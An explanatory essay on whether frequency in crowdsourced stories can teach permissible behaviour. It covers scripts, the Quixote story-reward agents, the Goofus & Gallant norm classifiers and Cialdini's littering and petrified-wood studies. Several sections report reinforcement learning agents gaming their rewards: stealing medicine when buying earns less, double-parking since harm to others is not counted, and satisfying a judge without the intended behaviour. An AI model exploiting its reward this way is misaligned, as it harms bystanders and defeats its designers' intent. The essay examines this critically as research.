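# Typical behavior and permissible behavior in learned scripts

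## Scripts, frequency and the terms of the question

A script is a structured record of the events in a familiar activity, such as eating in a restaurant or collecting a prescription, and their usual order. The idea comes from research on language understanding in the 1970s. Psychologists and computer scientists have since built scripts by asking many people to describe the same activity and keeping what the descriptions share. Such a script contains much information about what people usually do, but it is less clear whether it contains any about what they may or ought to do.

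Suppose 100 people each write a short story about collecting a prescription at a pharmacy. In 97 of the stories the customer pays, and in 92 the customer waits in line. In 30 the customer double-parks outside and boxes in another driver for the length of the errand. In one the customer lets the next person in line, who is in pain, go ahead, and in one the customer pushes in front of somebody. Those last two acts are equally rare, though one is kind and the other is wrong. Double-parking, which is also wrong, appears thirty times as often as the kind act.

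### What a script contains

In *Using Knowledge to Understand*, Schank, a computer scientist at Yale, defined a script as a causal chain that describes the "normal sequence of things in a familiar situation". He wanted programs to understand stories that leave most things unsaid. His restaurant script has four roles (customer, waitress, chef, cashier) and runs through entering, ordering, eating and exiting, with each action creating the conditions for the next. Eating and paying define the activity. Everything else can vary: the customer can order from a waiter or pick up dishes in a cafeteria, and can pay at the till or put the meal on a bill. Schank and the psychologist Robert Abelson developed the theory in a 1977 book.

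Bower, Black and Turner (1979), in *Scripts in Memory for Text*, illustrate the use of such a structure with a three-line story. John goes to a restaurant, orders lasagna, and later pays and leaves. Readers will readily answer that John ate the lasagna, although the story doesn't mention eating, because they fill in that step from the script.

A reader can use a script to fill a gap in a story as long as the missing step is likely. The customer in Schank's restaurant script leaves a tip, so a reader who knows the script can infer a tip that the story never mentions. This inference works equally well whether tipping is a duty, a courtesy or a habit, so the script serves Schank's purpose without recording which it is.

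### Learning a script from stories

Schank wrote his script by hand. Bower and colleagues wanted to know whether people agree on what such scripts contain. They first asked students for a common, boring story about a lecture or a visit to the doctor, but the students tended to write interesting stories about boring lectures. The researchers then asked for a list of about 20 actions that people generally perform, in order. The 33 students who described a restaurant meal produced 730 mentions of actions, and only four of these were of actions that no other student listed. An action entered the script if at least a quarter of the students mentioned it. The researchers admitted that this cut-off was somewhat arbitrary, though the data had a gap near that point. The script for attending a lecture included finding a seat, taking notes and daydreaming.

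That cut-off is based on event frequency, the share of collected stories in which an event occurs. If *n* of *N* stories contain the event, its frequency is *n*/*N*. In the invented set, double-parking has a frequency of 30/100, or 0.30. In *Towards Learning From Stories*, Harrison and Riedl (2016) call the same measure "importance" and use it to calculate rewards for a software agent.

Later researchers automated most of the work. Regneri, Koller and Pinkal, in *Learning Script Knowledge with Web Experiments*, gathered descriptions from volunteers over the internet and used an algorithm to line up the matching steps. Li, Lee-Urban and colleagues (2012), in *Crowdsourcing Narrative Intelligence*, paid anonymous online workers roughly 60 cents a story and asked them to put a single activity in each sentence. Their program then groups sentences with similar meanings, and each group becomes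 an event. "John paid for the medicine" and "John gave the cashier the money", for example, should be in the same group. The program compares the sentences' grammar, vocabulary and position in the story. Position matters because waiting in line for cinema tickets and for popcorn are different events that people describe in nearly the same words. The program leaves sentences ungrouped if they resemble too few others.

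Next comes the usual order. For each pair of events the program takes the *n* stories that mention both and counts the *k* stories in which event A comes before event B. It then computes a confidence that A belongs before B:

confidence = Σ C(*n*, *i*) / 2ⁿ, summed from *i* = 1 to *k*

Here C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* items from *n*. The sum is very nearly the chance that *n* tosses of a fair coin give at most *k* heads, so it is high when A comes first more often than chance would explain. Suppose ten stories mention both paying and receiving the medicine. If paying comes first in eight of them, the confidence is about 0.99. This is above the threshold of around 0.7 that Li and colleagues found worked well, so the program accepts the order. If the stories split five to five, the confidence is about 0.62 in each direction, and the program leaves the two events unordered.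 A second pass restores some rejected orderings where they bring the script closer to the average spacing of events in the stories.

Activities also branch, and Li, Lee-Urban and Riedl (2012), in *Toward Autonomous Crowd-Powered Creation of Interactive Narratives*, added a way to find the branches. Their program measures the mutual information between two events, which is how much the presence or absence of one reveals about the other:

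MI = Σ p(*a*, *b*) log [ p(*a*, *b*) / (p(*a*) p(*b*)) ]

The sum runs over the four combinations of present and absent, and p is the share of stories. When the value is high and the presence of one event predicts the absence of the other, the program treats the two as alternatives that never occur in the same story. Paying in cash and paying by card would be an example.

Sometimes two events are alternatives even though one usually precedes the other. The program generally treats an earlier event as a precondition of a later one, so in these cases the later event could never happen, because it would require an event that rules it out. To avoid this contradiction, the program marks such events as optional unless another route leads to the later one. "Optional" here means that a story can omit the event and still be coherent. In the paper's bank example, the teller's greeting is optional in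 this sense, which has no bearing on whether a teller owes customers a greeting.

Li, Lee-Urban and Riedl require at least four sentences for an event. In the 100 pharmacy stories, double-parking has 30 and would be included, while the kindness and the push have one each and would be left out. Even if either were included, a single story yields a confidence of only 0.5 for any ordering, well under the threshold. The finished script would therefore contain the common wrong but neither rare act. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method struggles with uncommon variations, and remark that the stories people find interesting usually depart from the norm.

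Stories also record what people choose to tell, so how often an event appears in them is not a measure of how often it happens. Harrison and Riedl (2016) point out in *Learning From Stories* that authors skip steps that seem too obvious to mention, which may be why the three invented customers never pay. Every frequency also describes a particular population, such as the class of Stanford undergraduates in the 1979 study or the contributors to the website "Dinners from Hell", whose accounts of meals supplied the restaurant script in *Learning to predict script events from domain specific text*.

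### Permission and duty

An act is permissible if it is not wrong to do, and forbidden, or impermissible, if it is. It is required if not doing it is wrong. Many permissible acts are not required. Most of these are matters of indifference, such as looking at a phone while waiting, but some are better than the alternative. Philosophers call these better acts supererogatory, meaning good but not required.

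In the pharmacy, paying is required unless an insurer has covered the whole price, because the medicine is not the customer's to take until someone has paid for it. Waiting is required when there is a line, unless someone has agreed to let the customer skip it. Giving up a place to a person in pain is good but not required, at least when the pain is bearable and the wait is short. It is required if the person is about to collapse. Pushing in front is forbidden, and so is double-parking that traps another driver. These are moral judgments, and the law can differ. A city may fine a driver for double-parking on an empty street at night, even though the act inconveniences nobody and may not be wrong.

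An act counts as common if it appears in 25 or more of the 100 stories, following the cut-off that Bower and colleagues used. The five acts then fall into four cells.

| | Permissible | Impermissible |
|---|---|---|
| **Common** | Pays (97); waits in line (92) | Double-parks and blocks a driver (30) |
| **Rare** | Lets a person in pain go ahead (1) | Pushes in front of someone (1) |

Counting determines an act's row but not its column. If the cut-off rose from 25 to 40, double-parking would drop to the lower row but would be just as wrong. A learner that took common acts for permissible and rare ones for impermissible would judge paying, waiting and pushing correctly, but would misjudge double-parking, a common wrong, and the kindness, a rare permissible act. Some rare permissible acts are merely odd rather than admirable, such as paying for the medicine entirely in small coins, which would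 probably appear in one story or none.

The table also does not distinguish required acts from optional ones. It lists both paying and giving up one's place as permissible, although one is a debt and the other a gift. Frequency does not show which acts are required either. The two required acts in the example happen to be the most common, but 95 of the 100 customers could just as easily have looked at their phones, and they would have had no duty to do so.

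### Three questions about one act

How often people do something, whether people approve of it, and whether it is permissible are separate questions that call for different kinds of evidence. Researchers can measure frequency by counting, once they have settled on a population. Approval is also a fact about people, but to measure it researchers have to ask them or watch how they react to the act. Social psychologists call what most people do a descriptive norm and what most people approve of an injunctive norm. Whether an act is permissible depends on other kinds of reasons, such as whom it harms and, when someone cuts in line, who had a claim to the place.

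A behavior can be common even if people disapprove of it. The 30 customers who double-park outside the pharmacy might all be annoyed to find someone else doing it. People can also approve of behavior that is not permissible. Suppose the regular customers of a small-town pharmacy all approve when the pharmacist makes foreigners wait until last. A survey would detect their approval, but the practice is still unjust. Or suppose a customer with a new and complicated medicine asks several careful questions while the line grows. Most of the people waiting may disapprove, but the customer does nothing wrong. An argument from "this is common" to "this is permissible" by way of approval therefore needs two inferences, and evidence for one does not support the other.

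Some research on scripts uses words that blur these steps. Li and colleagues write that scripts can capture "social and cultural norms" as well as technical knowledge. Their examples are ordering drinks before food and buying popcorn before finding a seat, and they say that getting these wrong can lead to unbelievable characters, failed communication and extra effort in coordinating with others. Those are real problems for a program that has to act alongside people. But someone who finds a seat first and then goes back for popcorn has wronged nobody, so "norm" here means roughly what people expect. The researchers' test fits this reading. They showed 144 workers pairs of events from a script for a cinema date and asked which event was more likely to come first. For events that the script placed directly one after the other, the workers' answers matched the script 70 percent of the time, and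 every time when the workers were unanimous. This is decent evidence that the script records the usual order of events, but the researchers did not ask whether any of the events was acceptable.

Harrison and Riedl go further and call the set of event sequences that a script allows the "space of acceptable behaviors". Both groups also call a sequence "legal" when it respects the script's ordering and its alternatives. These terms cause few problems for a trip to the pharmacy, since most of what people do there is acceptable. They are harder to defend for the script that Li, Lee-Urban and Riedl learned from 60 crowdsourced stories about robbing a bank. Its 31 events include pointing a gun at the teller and demanding money, and the program found at least 149,148 different "legal" sequences in it. The threats are typical of that activity, since the frequencies come only from stories about robberies,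 but they are as wrong there as anywhere else.

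## How agents trained on stories turn frequency into reward

In 2016 Harrison and Riedl, computer scientists at the Georgia Institute of Technology, used scripts to train agents, which are programs that choose actions in a simulated world. They wanted to let people who cannot write code train an agent by telling it stories. Their system, Quixote, converts a script into rewards, and its first version based the size of each reward on event frequency.

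### From stories to rewards

Quixote uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually learns to favor the actions that lead to the highest total. A programmer usually decides what earns a reward. This is harder than it looks, because the agent will do whatever earns the most. If it is rewarded only for bringing medicine home, it will steal the medicine, since stealing takes fewer steps than paying.

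Harrison and Riedl reward the steps of a story instead. They start from a script, which they call a plot graph. As before, it records the events, their order and which events exclude each other. *Story Generation with Crowdsourced Plot Graphs*, a 2013 paper by Li and colleagues, introduced the method for building a plot graph from crowdsourced stories.

The program then writes out every sequence that the graph allows and merges the sequences into a tree, in which each path from the root to a tip is one complete story. If a customer can withdraw money and get a prescription in either order, the tree has a branch for each order, and the visit to the pharmacy appears on both. A point in the tree therefore records which steps of the story the agent has completed. The agent needs this record because some steps, such as entering a building, can be repeated, and an agent rewarded every time it entered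 the bank could walk in and out forever. With the record, the agent earns the reward for entering the bank once, and after that only the next steps of the story earn a reward.

The rewards follow two rules:

reward = 10 × (share of stories that contain the event), if the event continues an allowed story

reward = −1, for everything else

Harrison and Riedl reason that people mention an event more often when it matters more to how the story turns out, so they use the share as a measure of importance, not of approval. Their only justification for the base value of 10 is that it worked in their first test, and they expected other simulated worlds to need other values.

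### Pharmacy World

That first test took place in Pharmacy World, a grid with a house, a bank, a doctor's office, a clinic and a pharmacy. The agent has to bring medicine home. Strong drugs are the better result, but buying them requires money and a prescription, while weak drugs require only money. The agent needs an examination at the clinic or the doctor's office to get a prescription, and each examination fails a quarter of the time. The agent can also steal. Harrison and Riedl included the weak drugs so that an agent that never gets a prescription can still finish without stealing.

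Harrison and Riedl drew this plot graph by hand, without using crowdsourced stories, and it generated 213 stories and a tree with 827 nodes. In a longer paper with Siddhartha Banerjee, however, they say they wrote the 213 stories by hand. In both accounts, the stories came from the researchers, so the frequencies behind the rewards are not evidence of how real customers behave.

The agent trained for 200,000 episodes, each a full attempt at the errand, with a standard method called Q-learning. The agent keeps an estimate Q(*s*, *a*) of the total reward that will follow if it takes action *a* in state *s*, and corrects the estimate after every step:

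Q(*s*, *a*) ← Q(*s*, *a*) + α [ *r* + γ max Q(*s′*, *a′*) − Q(*s*, *a*) ]

Here *r* is the reward just received, *s′* is the new state, and the maximum is over the actions available in *s′*. Harrison and Riedl set α to 0.5, which moves the old estimate halfway toward the new evidence, and γ to 1, which gives a late reward the same weight as an immediate one. The agent acts mostly at random at first and later mostly picks the action with the highest estimate.

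The trained agent goes to the clinic for an examination, withdraws money at the bank, buys the strong drugs and goes home. If the clinic visit fails, it tries the doctor's office after the bank. If that fails too, which should happen in about one run in 16, it buys the weak drugs. All three routes are among the 213 stories, and the agent doesn't steal in any of them.

In Pharmacy World, the agent has to request the drugs before it can buy them, so buying takes two steps and stealing takes one. Suppose half the stories contain the purchase. The request then has a reward of −1 and the purchase has a reward of 5, for a total of 4, while stealing has a reward of −1. The agent avoids stealing only because buying earns a higher total reward. Stealing has the same reward as walking across an empty square, so nothing in the rewards marks it as forbidden.

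The longer paper confirms this. Harrison and Riedl removed single events from the tree to simulate a story event that the program cannot match to any action in the agent's world. Most removals did no harm, but the agent went back to stealing when they removed withdrawing money, buying the strong drugs or buying the weak drugs. In the example above, the honest route would now carry a penalty of 2 and the theft still 1. The agent also stole when the program matched "buy strong drugs" both to purchasing them and to simply picking them up. Both actions then earned the 5, and picking them up saved a step. They concluded that someone has to tune the rewards carefully wherever an action has a socially unacceptable alternative. That person must already know which alternatives are unacceptable, because the frequencies do not show it.

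Harrison, Banerjee and Riedl also asked 83 people to watch replays of pairs of agents and choose the more humanlike one. In 108 comparisons with an agent rewarded only for getting home with drugs, participants chose the Quixote agent 74 times, the other agent 20 times, and neither 14 times. Against an agent modeled on the play of three people, the Quixote agent won only 14 of 91 comparisons and lost 42. The researchers suspect that it looked odd because it went to the bank between two attempts at a prescription, whereas the human players finished one task before starting the next. Such a detour has nothing to do with ethics. Participants were judging how typical the behavior looked, and impermissible behavior such as double-parking can look entirely human.

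### The rule applied to the invented pharmacy

The 100 invented stories about collecting a prescription show what the rule does when a script includes a common but wrong act. Suppose an agent learns from these stories in a world where it can perform all five acts.

| Event | Stories | Reward if the script keeps the event | Reward if the program discards one-story events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays | 97 | 9.7 | 9.7 |
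| Waits in line | 92 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| Double-parks and blocks a driver | 30 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Lets a person in pain go ahead | 1 | 0.1 | −1 |
| Pushes in front of someone | 1 | 0.1 | −1 |

Paying and waiting earn the most, as one would hope. But the agent also earns 3.0 for trapping another driver, thirty times what it earns for either the kind act or the push. In practice the script would probably leave out these two rare acts, and the agent would then lose a point for either one, as it does for any step outside the script.

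Whether the agent double-parks depends on its alternatives. Suppose 50 of the stories mention a car park, so that using it earns 5.0, and the agent cannot both park there and double-park. If the car park is next door, the agent uses it. If the walk from the car park takes three extra steps, the car park yields only 2.0 and the agent double-parks, since its calculation never includes the harm to the driver it blocks.

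This would be a serious objection to a theory of right action, but Harrison and Riedl were trying to produce believable behavior. In their papers, "acceptable" means within the space of the stories, and they tested for it by checking whether the learned behavior matched a story the graph allows. By that standard, double-parking is acceptable and the agent has succeeded. The problem arises when readers take "acceptable" in its everyday sense, which Harrison and Riedl encourage when they credit the method with preventing "psychotic" behavior such as theft.

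### Robbery World

In *Learning From Stories*, Harrison and Riedl used Quixote to train an agent to act out a bank robbery in Robbery World. The three characters are John, the robber; Sally, the teller; and the police. They can take 97 actions in total, and the learned policy chooses for all three. The script came from 60 crowdsourced stories in which people described how they thought a bank robbery would take place. In one story, John shows Sally his gun, demands the money and leaves with it, and the police later catch him.

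The rewards work slightly differently here. Writers who know nothing about the simulation will not use its names for actions, so Quixote has to match the two by their wording. It turns each sentence and each action label into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and then computes an average similarity:

sim(*E*, *A*) = (1/*n*) Σ cos(*e*, *A*)

*E* is an event made up of *n* sentences *e*, *A* is the label of an action, and the cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. An action matches an event if their similarity exceeds a threshold. An action that advances a story earns twice this similarity, and every other action earns −1. Frequency no longer sets the size of the reward, but it still influences which events enter the script, because sentences that group with no others drop out.

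For comparison, Harrison and Riedl first trained agents without stories. When the reward came from reaching an ending, the police arrived at once and arrested John before he had the money. When it came from John's leaving with the money, he walked in, opened the cash register, took the money and left. They counted both results as failures because neither matched any story. In every story John deals with Sally or the police, but in the second result he dealt with nobody. Taking money from a cash register without threatening anyone is a lesser wrong than taking it at gunpoint, but only the robbery at gunpoint could match a story.

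Every agent trained with the stories passed. The behavior followed one of the stories when the researchers matched actions to events by hand, and again when a program matched them at a similarity threshold of 0.8. That threshold left only three distinct stories and a tree of 11 nodes, and the police never appeared because the program had matched none of their actions to an event. At 0.7 there were 52 stories, and the behavior resembled the hand-matched version. At 0.6 there were 2,936 stories and many false matches. John kept showing Sally the gun because that action counted as many different events. Harrison and Riedl concede that this would look unnatural to most people, even though it technically fits a story.

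A robber who behaves like a robber is right for a video game, one of the uses the researchers had in mind. The method that produced an honest customer also produced the armed robber in Robbery World, and by the researchers' criterion both were successes.

### Do stories carry a culture's values?

Harrison and Riedl hoped stories could do more than make characters believable. Riedl and Harrison (2016), in *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents*, hypothesize that a machine that understands stories can learn a culture's unstated values. Riedl (2016), in *Computational Narrative Intelligence*, argues that protagonists act out the values of their culture, whether they are eating at a restaurant or saving the world. A Georgia Tech press release, also titled *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016), presents Quixote as an application of this idea, in which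 the agent earns rewards for acting like the protagonist rather than the antagonist.

The agent in Pharmacy World behaves like a decent customer, which seems to support the claim, but Harrison and Riedl wrote the stories themselves and left out theft. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can learn the restraint its teachers put into a script, but not that a culture's stories would have supplied that restraint.

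The Robbery World stories did come from the public, and their central character is a criminal. Riedl addresses such cases in a radio interview, Science Friday's *Storytelling Teaches Robots Right and Wrong* (2016). He says that bad characters tend to get what they deserve, so a learner could in theory work out that certain behavior ends badly. The robbery story described above fits this pattern, because a court convicts John at the end. Quixote, however, rewards each event as it happens, whoever performs it and however the story ends. Showing the gun advances the story, and so does the arrest, so both earn a reward. A system that learned from outcomes might do better, but it would depend on stories in which wrongdoers are caught.

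In the same interview, the host objects that a machine watching television would conclude that life is mostly shooting. Riedl answers that across everything a society writes, the most frequent patterns "tend to be the values" it cherishes, and that antiheroes are a small minority. He is inferring what people approve of from what is common in stories, but he gives a reason to doubt this inference in his own position paper, where he points out that stories worth telling are outliers. A news report about a bank robbery contains whatever made that robbery unusual, so a program that read only such reports would never learn what most robberies have in common. Frequency in published stories therefore reflects what interests readers as well as what they value. Researchers can get around this by paying people to write typical stories, as Li and colleagues did, but those stories show only what is typical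 of the requested activity, which may be a crime such as robbery.

Riedl also observes that people who tell the system a simple story about an errand describe "what should happen". He immediately rephrases this as what the computer should expect to happen, which is different. A traveler should expect a delay at a busy airport, but that doesn't mean airports ought to delay people. The observation is probably partly true, though, because someone who writes a short story about a pharmacy for a stranger is likely to leave out shoplifting, and perhaps the double-parking as well. To the extent that writers do this, the frequencies in their stories reflect some of what they approve of. How much depends on how candid the writers are and whether they see the act as wrong at all.

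### Labels from a comic strip

A more direct way to teach an agent what people approve of is to label acts as proper or improper. In *Learning Norms from Stories* (2019), Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues, including Harrison and Riedl, found ready-made labels in *Goofus & Gallant*, a comic strip that has run in an American children's magazine since 1940. Its two characters face the same everyday situations. Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus never does.

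The researchers took 1,387 sentences from strips published between 1995 and 2017 and replaced the characters' names with pronouns so that a program could not just learn the names. They labeled everything Gallant does "normative" and everything Goofus does "non-normative", then trained classifiers on half the sentences and tested them on the other half. The best classifier was BERT, a language model that had already been trained on large amounts of ordinary text. It labeled 61.4 percent of the test sentences correctly before any training on the comic, and 90.8 percent after fine-tuning (further training on the labeled examples).

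This result comes entirely from the labels and could not have come from frequency. The precision and recall figures that Frazier and colleagues report imply that the test sentences split about 51 to 49, so proper and improper behavior are almost equally common in the comic. The researchers note that anyone who swapped the labels could train a model with the opposite preferences, and the sentences and their frequencies would stay the same.

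The labels record what a magazine's makers approve of in American children. They cover manners and chores as well as moral matters, and Frazier and colleagues describe them as Western, specifically American, norms. Because the comic supplies the approval directly, the classifier does not have to infer what is approved from what is common, but it still provides no way to tell whether approved behavior is permissible.

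Frazier and colleagues then tested the classifier on other kinds of writing, including items from *Plotto*, a 1920s catalog of plot ideas for authors, and fans' summaries of science fiction shows and films. Without further training, the fine-tuned BERT labeled 74.1 percent of the *Plotto* items and 65.0 percent of the science fiction items correctly. With additional training on each set, it reached 83.8 and 87.4 percent.

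The results without additional training are weaker than they look. Judging from the reported precision and recall, about three quarters of the *Plotto* items have the same label, so a program that always guessed that label would also score about 74 percent. The classifier did distinguish the labels to some extent, since it found roughly half the items with the rarer label, and a constant guess would find none. On the science fiction set, a constant guess would score about 63 percent. XLNet, another language model that the group fine-tuned on the comic, did better there, at 73.1 percent, but scored only 54.3 percent on *Plotto*.

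### What the word "surprising" measured

Unlike the comic, *Plotto* and the science fiction summaries did not come with labels, so Frazier and colleagues paid online workers to label each item as normative or non-normative, with five votes per item. For *Plotto*, they told workers to consider whether the behavior would be surprising in its context. They used a similar procedure for the science fiction items, asking workers to judge each act by the standards of its fictional universe.

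The instruction brings frequency back into labels that were supposed to reflect approval, because an act is surprising if people rarely do it in such circumstances, whether it is cruel or generous. At the invented pharmacy, a worker who followed the instruction literally would label double-parking as normative, because it surprises nobody, and giving up one's place to a person in pain as non-normative.

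The workers probably didn't follow it so literally. One *Plotto* item describes a man heavily in debt who forges a friend's name to save himself from ruin. Forgery is not surprising from a desperate man in a melodrama, but the item's final label is non-normative. At least some workers seem to have judged whether the act was wrong. The labels therefore mix expectation and approval in unknown proportions.

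The researchers then dropped any *Plotto* item on which more than one of the five workers disagreed with the rest, and any science fiction item on which even one did. This reduced *Plotto* from 900 items to 555 and the science fiction set from 800 to 445. Many of the lost items were probably just vague, and removing vague items is normal practice. But the rules would also tend to remove acts that are common but wrong, or rare but kind, because these are the most likely to divide workers. Suppose three workers label double-parking normative because people do it all the time, and two label it non-normative because it traps a driver. Either rule would remove the item. Among the items that remain, unsurprising acts are mostly acceptable and surprising ones mostly not, so a classifier can score well on them whether it has learned to detect approval or only typicality.

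The same procedure may explain an odd result with the comic itself. When 20 people labeled *Goofus & Gallant* sentences under the protocol used for the other two sets, they agreed with the strip only 81.8 percent of the time, nine percentage points below the fine-tuned classifier. Perhaps some of them did not find it surprising that a child leaves his toys on the floor. The classifier also had the advantage of having trained on hundreds of sentences from the same strip.

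### Agents with two rewards

Frazier and colleagues suggested that their classifier could serve as a normative prior, a leaning toward approved behavior that an agent brings to any task. *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues, 2021) tested this idea with agents that respond to both a reward for the task and a score from the comic-trained classifier. A programmer can then specify the task without anticipating every way of doing it badly.

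The agent reads and acts through text in three small worlds. In Playground World, a child gets ready for a game and can help or annoy teammates. In Superhero World, the agent has to stop a bank robbery, and the violent route, which includes beating an informant and shooting the robber, is shorter than the peaceful one. In Clerk World, a post office worker earns rewards for stamping forms, but each time the worker helps a customer or a colleague, one form stops earning a reward. Helping is like giving up one's place at the pharmacy, because nobody requires it and the helper loses something by doing it.

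The classifier gives each described action two scores, *L*₊ for normative and *L*₋ for non-normative. Al Nahian and colleagues combined these with the task in three ways:

- GG-pos: reward = task reward × *L*₊
- GG-mix: reward = task reward × (*L*₊ − *L*₋)
- GG-shaped: the reward stays as it was, but the agent multiplies its own preference for each action by (*L*₊ − *L*₋) before choosing

In Superhero World, an agent with only the task reward learned the violent route, while GG-pos and GG-mix almost always took the peaceful one. In Clerk World, those two agents hardly ever helped anyone. The researchers suspect that the normative reward was too small to make up for the lost forms. A simpler possible explanation, based on the formulas, is that helping earns no task reward, and multiplying zero by any score gives zero. GG-shaped avoids this problem because it changes the choice directly. In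 Clerk World, it took two to six times as many normative actions as the others, but its task score fell to about 40 percent of the best observed.

This improves on the frequency rule because an agent can now give up some of its reward to do something kind, even if no story about post offices mentions it. However, the measure of success is loose. In Playground World and Clerk World, Al Nahian and colleagues define a normative action as any action that is not on the shortest path to the goal and does not cause the task to fail. Read literally, that definition would include annoying a teammate.

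The classifier was also unreliable outside the comic. Al Nahian and colleagues had online workers write three descriptions of each action, then averaged the classifier's confidence across them. The averages favored "normative" for shooting the robbers (0.324 against 0.289) and for annoying teammates (0.345 against 0.218), and "non-normative" for going south (0.365 against 0.279). With one of the three sets of descriptions, the GG-mix agent in Superhero World stopped strongly preferring the peaceful route and mixed the two routes, although the actions were the same. The researchers also state that earlier work reached 83 and 85 percent on new kinds of text without further training, but the 2019 classifier reached that range only after further training on those texts.

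Al Nahian and colleagues describe their approach as descriptive ethics, the study of what a particular group considers right, and they caution against using such models in real situations. Later researchers kept the separate judge but replaced the comic strip. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) surveys several of these systems. One of them, GALAD, uses language models trained on social common sense to restrict which actions an agent may consider. Its developers reported 25 percent fewer harmful acts than existing value-alignment methods and a 4 percent improvement in task performance. In another, a simulated "social observer" gives agents questionnaires about current norms, and the agents that score best pass on their traits to the next generation. Alcaraz notes that all these systems depend on some mechanism for judging behavior and can be only as good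 as that mechanism. He also warns that reinforcement learning agents tend to exploit loopholes in their reward, so an agent may learn to satisfy the judge without behaving as the agent's designers intended.

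## Descriptive norms and injunctive norms

The reward rule in Pharmacy World used what people do, or at least what stories report them doing, while the classifier trained on *Goofus & Gallant* used what people approve of. Social psychologists have called both "norms", which made it hard to tell whether norms influence behavior at all. In *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990) distinguished descriptive norms (what most people do) from injunctive norms (what most people approve or disapprove of) and argued that each gives people a different motive.

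A descriptive norm gives people evidence about what works. A traveler at an unfamiliar station who sees everyone walk to the far end of the platform will probably do well to follow, even without knowing why. People also copy each other when nothing moral is at stake. Cialdini and colleagues cite experiments in which people chose a product, or looked up at the sky, because others had. An injunctive norm works through the prospect of approval or disapproval. The same traveler may keep his feet off the seats because other passengers would glare, and he still has that reason after several people put theirs up.

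People usually approve of what they commonly do, so descriptive and injunctive norms tend to favor the same act. The researchers therefore looked for a case where the two conflict. According to their focus theory, people follow whichever norm has their attention at the moment. If many people in a place do something that most people disapprove of, a newcomer should be more likely to do it when thinking about how common it is, and less likely when thinking about the disapproval.

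### Littering

Littering suited the test because Americans widely disapprove of it, while the amount of litter on the ground, which shows what people do, varies from place to place. In the first experiment, 139 hospital visitors walked back to their cars in a parking garage. The researchers had either cleaned the floor or covered it with litter, and had put a handbill under each car's windshield wiper. On the way, each visitor met a stranger who worked for the researchers and who either dropped a handbill, which drew the visitor's attention to the floor, or just walked past.

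Society's disapproval of littering was the same in every condition, and only the state of the floor and the attention drawn to it varied. On the littered floor, 32 percent of visitors dropped their own handbill if the stranger had just walked past, and 54 percent did if the stranger had littered. On the clean floor, littering fell from 14 percent to 6 percent when the stranger littered. If visitors had simply been imitating the stranger, it would have risen there too. Neither change was statistically significant alone, but the state of the floor had a significantly larger effect when the stranger littered.

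A later experiment gave firmer evidence for the decrease in littering on a clean floor. The researchers put fliers in the mailboxes of a women's dormitory and watched what 484 residents did with them. When the floor was clean, 10.7 percent dropped the flier. When the floor was clean except for a piece of watermelon rind, only 3.6 percent did, presumably because the rind made them notice how clean the rest was. When litter covered the floor, 26.7 percent dropped the flier.

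The researchers accidentally discovered a way to vary signs of disapproval. On a windy day in the garage, their litter blew into a neat line against a wall, as if someone had swept it, and almost nobody added to it. They then repeated the experiment with 127 visitors in a heavily littered garage, sweeping the litter into piles for some of them. The stranger's dropped handbill raised littering from 33 to 45 percent when the litter was scattered, but lowered it from 29 to 18 percent when the litter was in piles. The amount of litter was about the same, but the piles suggested that somebody minded. However, they also left most of the floor clear, which may have weakened the impression that everybody litters there.

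The last experiment avoided this problem by leaving the surroundings alone, so the descriptive norm stayed fixed and only the reminder of disapproval varied. The researchers put handbills on 259 cars at a public library. Of the drivers whose handbill had a message against littering, 10 percent threw it on the ground. The share was 15 percent for a message about recycling, 18 percent for one about turning off lights, 22 percent for one about voting, and 25 percent for one about an art museum. Littering increased as the message became less related to it.

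These results support the influence of disapproval better than they support the full theory. Cialdini and colleagues concede that a single piece of litter may remind people that society objects to littering, so the injunctive norm could also explain the drop in littering on clean floors. They could not check what people were thinking about. *The Transsituational Influence of Social Norms* (Reno, Cialdini and Kallgren, 1993) reports three further studies in which attention to disapproval reduced littering in both clean and littered places, even when people had received the reminder somewhere else. Attention to what others did had a much less general effect.

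### Signs in the Petrified Forest

Petrified Forest National Park in Arizona was losing more than a ton of fossilized wood a month to theft by visitors, and its signs announced the scale of the loss. In *Managing social norms for persuasive impact*, Cialdini, Demaine and colleagues (2006) suspected that such signs encouraged theft by making it look normal. Over five weekends, they placed marked pieces of wood along three paths, put one of four signs at the start of each path, and counted the missing pieces every two hours. The study included 2,655 visitors.

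| Norm | Main wording of the sign | Pieces stolen |
|---|---|---|
| Injunctive | "Please don't remove the petrified wood from the park" | 5 of 300 (1.67%) |
| Injunctive | "Please leave petrified wood in the park" | 16 of 300 (5.33%) |
| Descriptive | "The vast majority of past visitors have left the petrified wood in the park" | 15 of 300 (5.00%) |
| Descriptive | "Many past visitors have removed the petrified wood from the park" | 19 of 240 (7.92%) |

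Past visitors' behavior and the public's opinion of it were the same for everyone who walked the paths. The signs changed only which of these facts visitors had in mind. Theft was lowest with the sign asking visitors not to remove wood and highest with the sign about past thefts, and each of these differed significantly from the other three signs combined. But the counts are small, and the two descriptive signs did not differ significantly from each other. The paper compares the signs only with one another, so it does not show that any of them was worse than no sign.

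Both descriptive signs were true. Fewer than 5 percent of visitors take wood, so the vast majority leave it. But the park has about a million visitors a year, so many people have taken some. The same frequency can therefore make an act look rare or common, depending on whether people hear the percentage or the total number.

### A neighbor's electricity bill

Household electricity use differs from theft and littering in that no particular amount is clearly right or wrong. For *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms* (2007), Schultz, Nolan and colleagues read the electricity meters of 290 homes in a Californian town and left notes on the doors. Each note gave the household's daily use, the neighborhood average and tips for saving energy. On half the notes, the researchers also drew a happy face if the household had used less than average and a sad face if it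 had used more.

When the note had no face, households that started above the average cut their use by 1.22 kilowatt-hours a day, from 21.47 to 20.25, while those that started below it increased theirs by 0.89, from 10.38 to 11.27. Learning the average seems to have moved both groups toward it. When the note had a happy face, low users' consumption rose by only 0.24, which was not statistically significant. Both groups of low users received the same descriptive information, the average, and differed only in the sign of approval.

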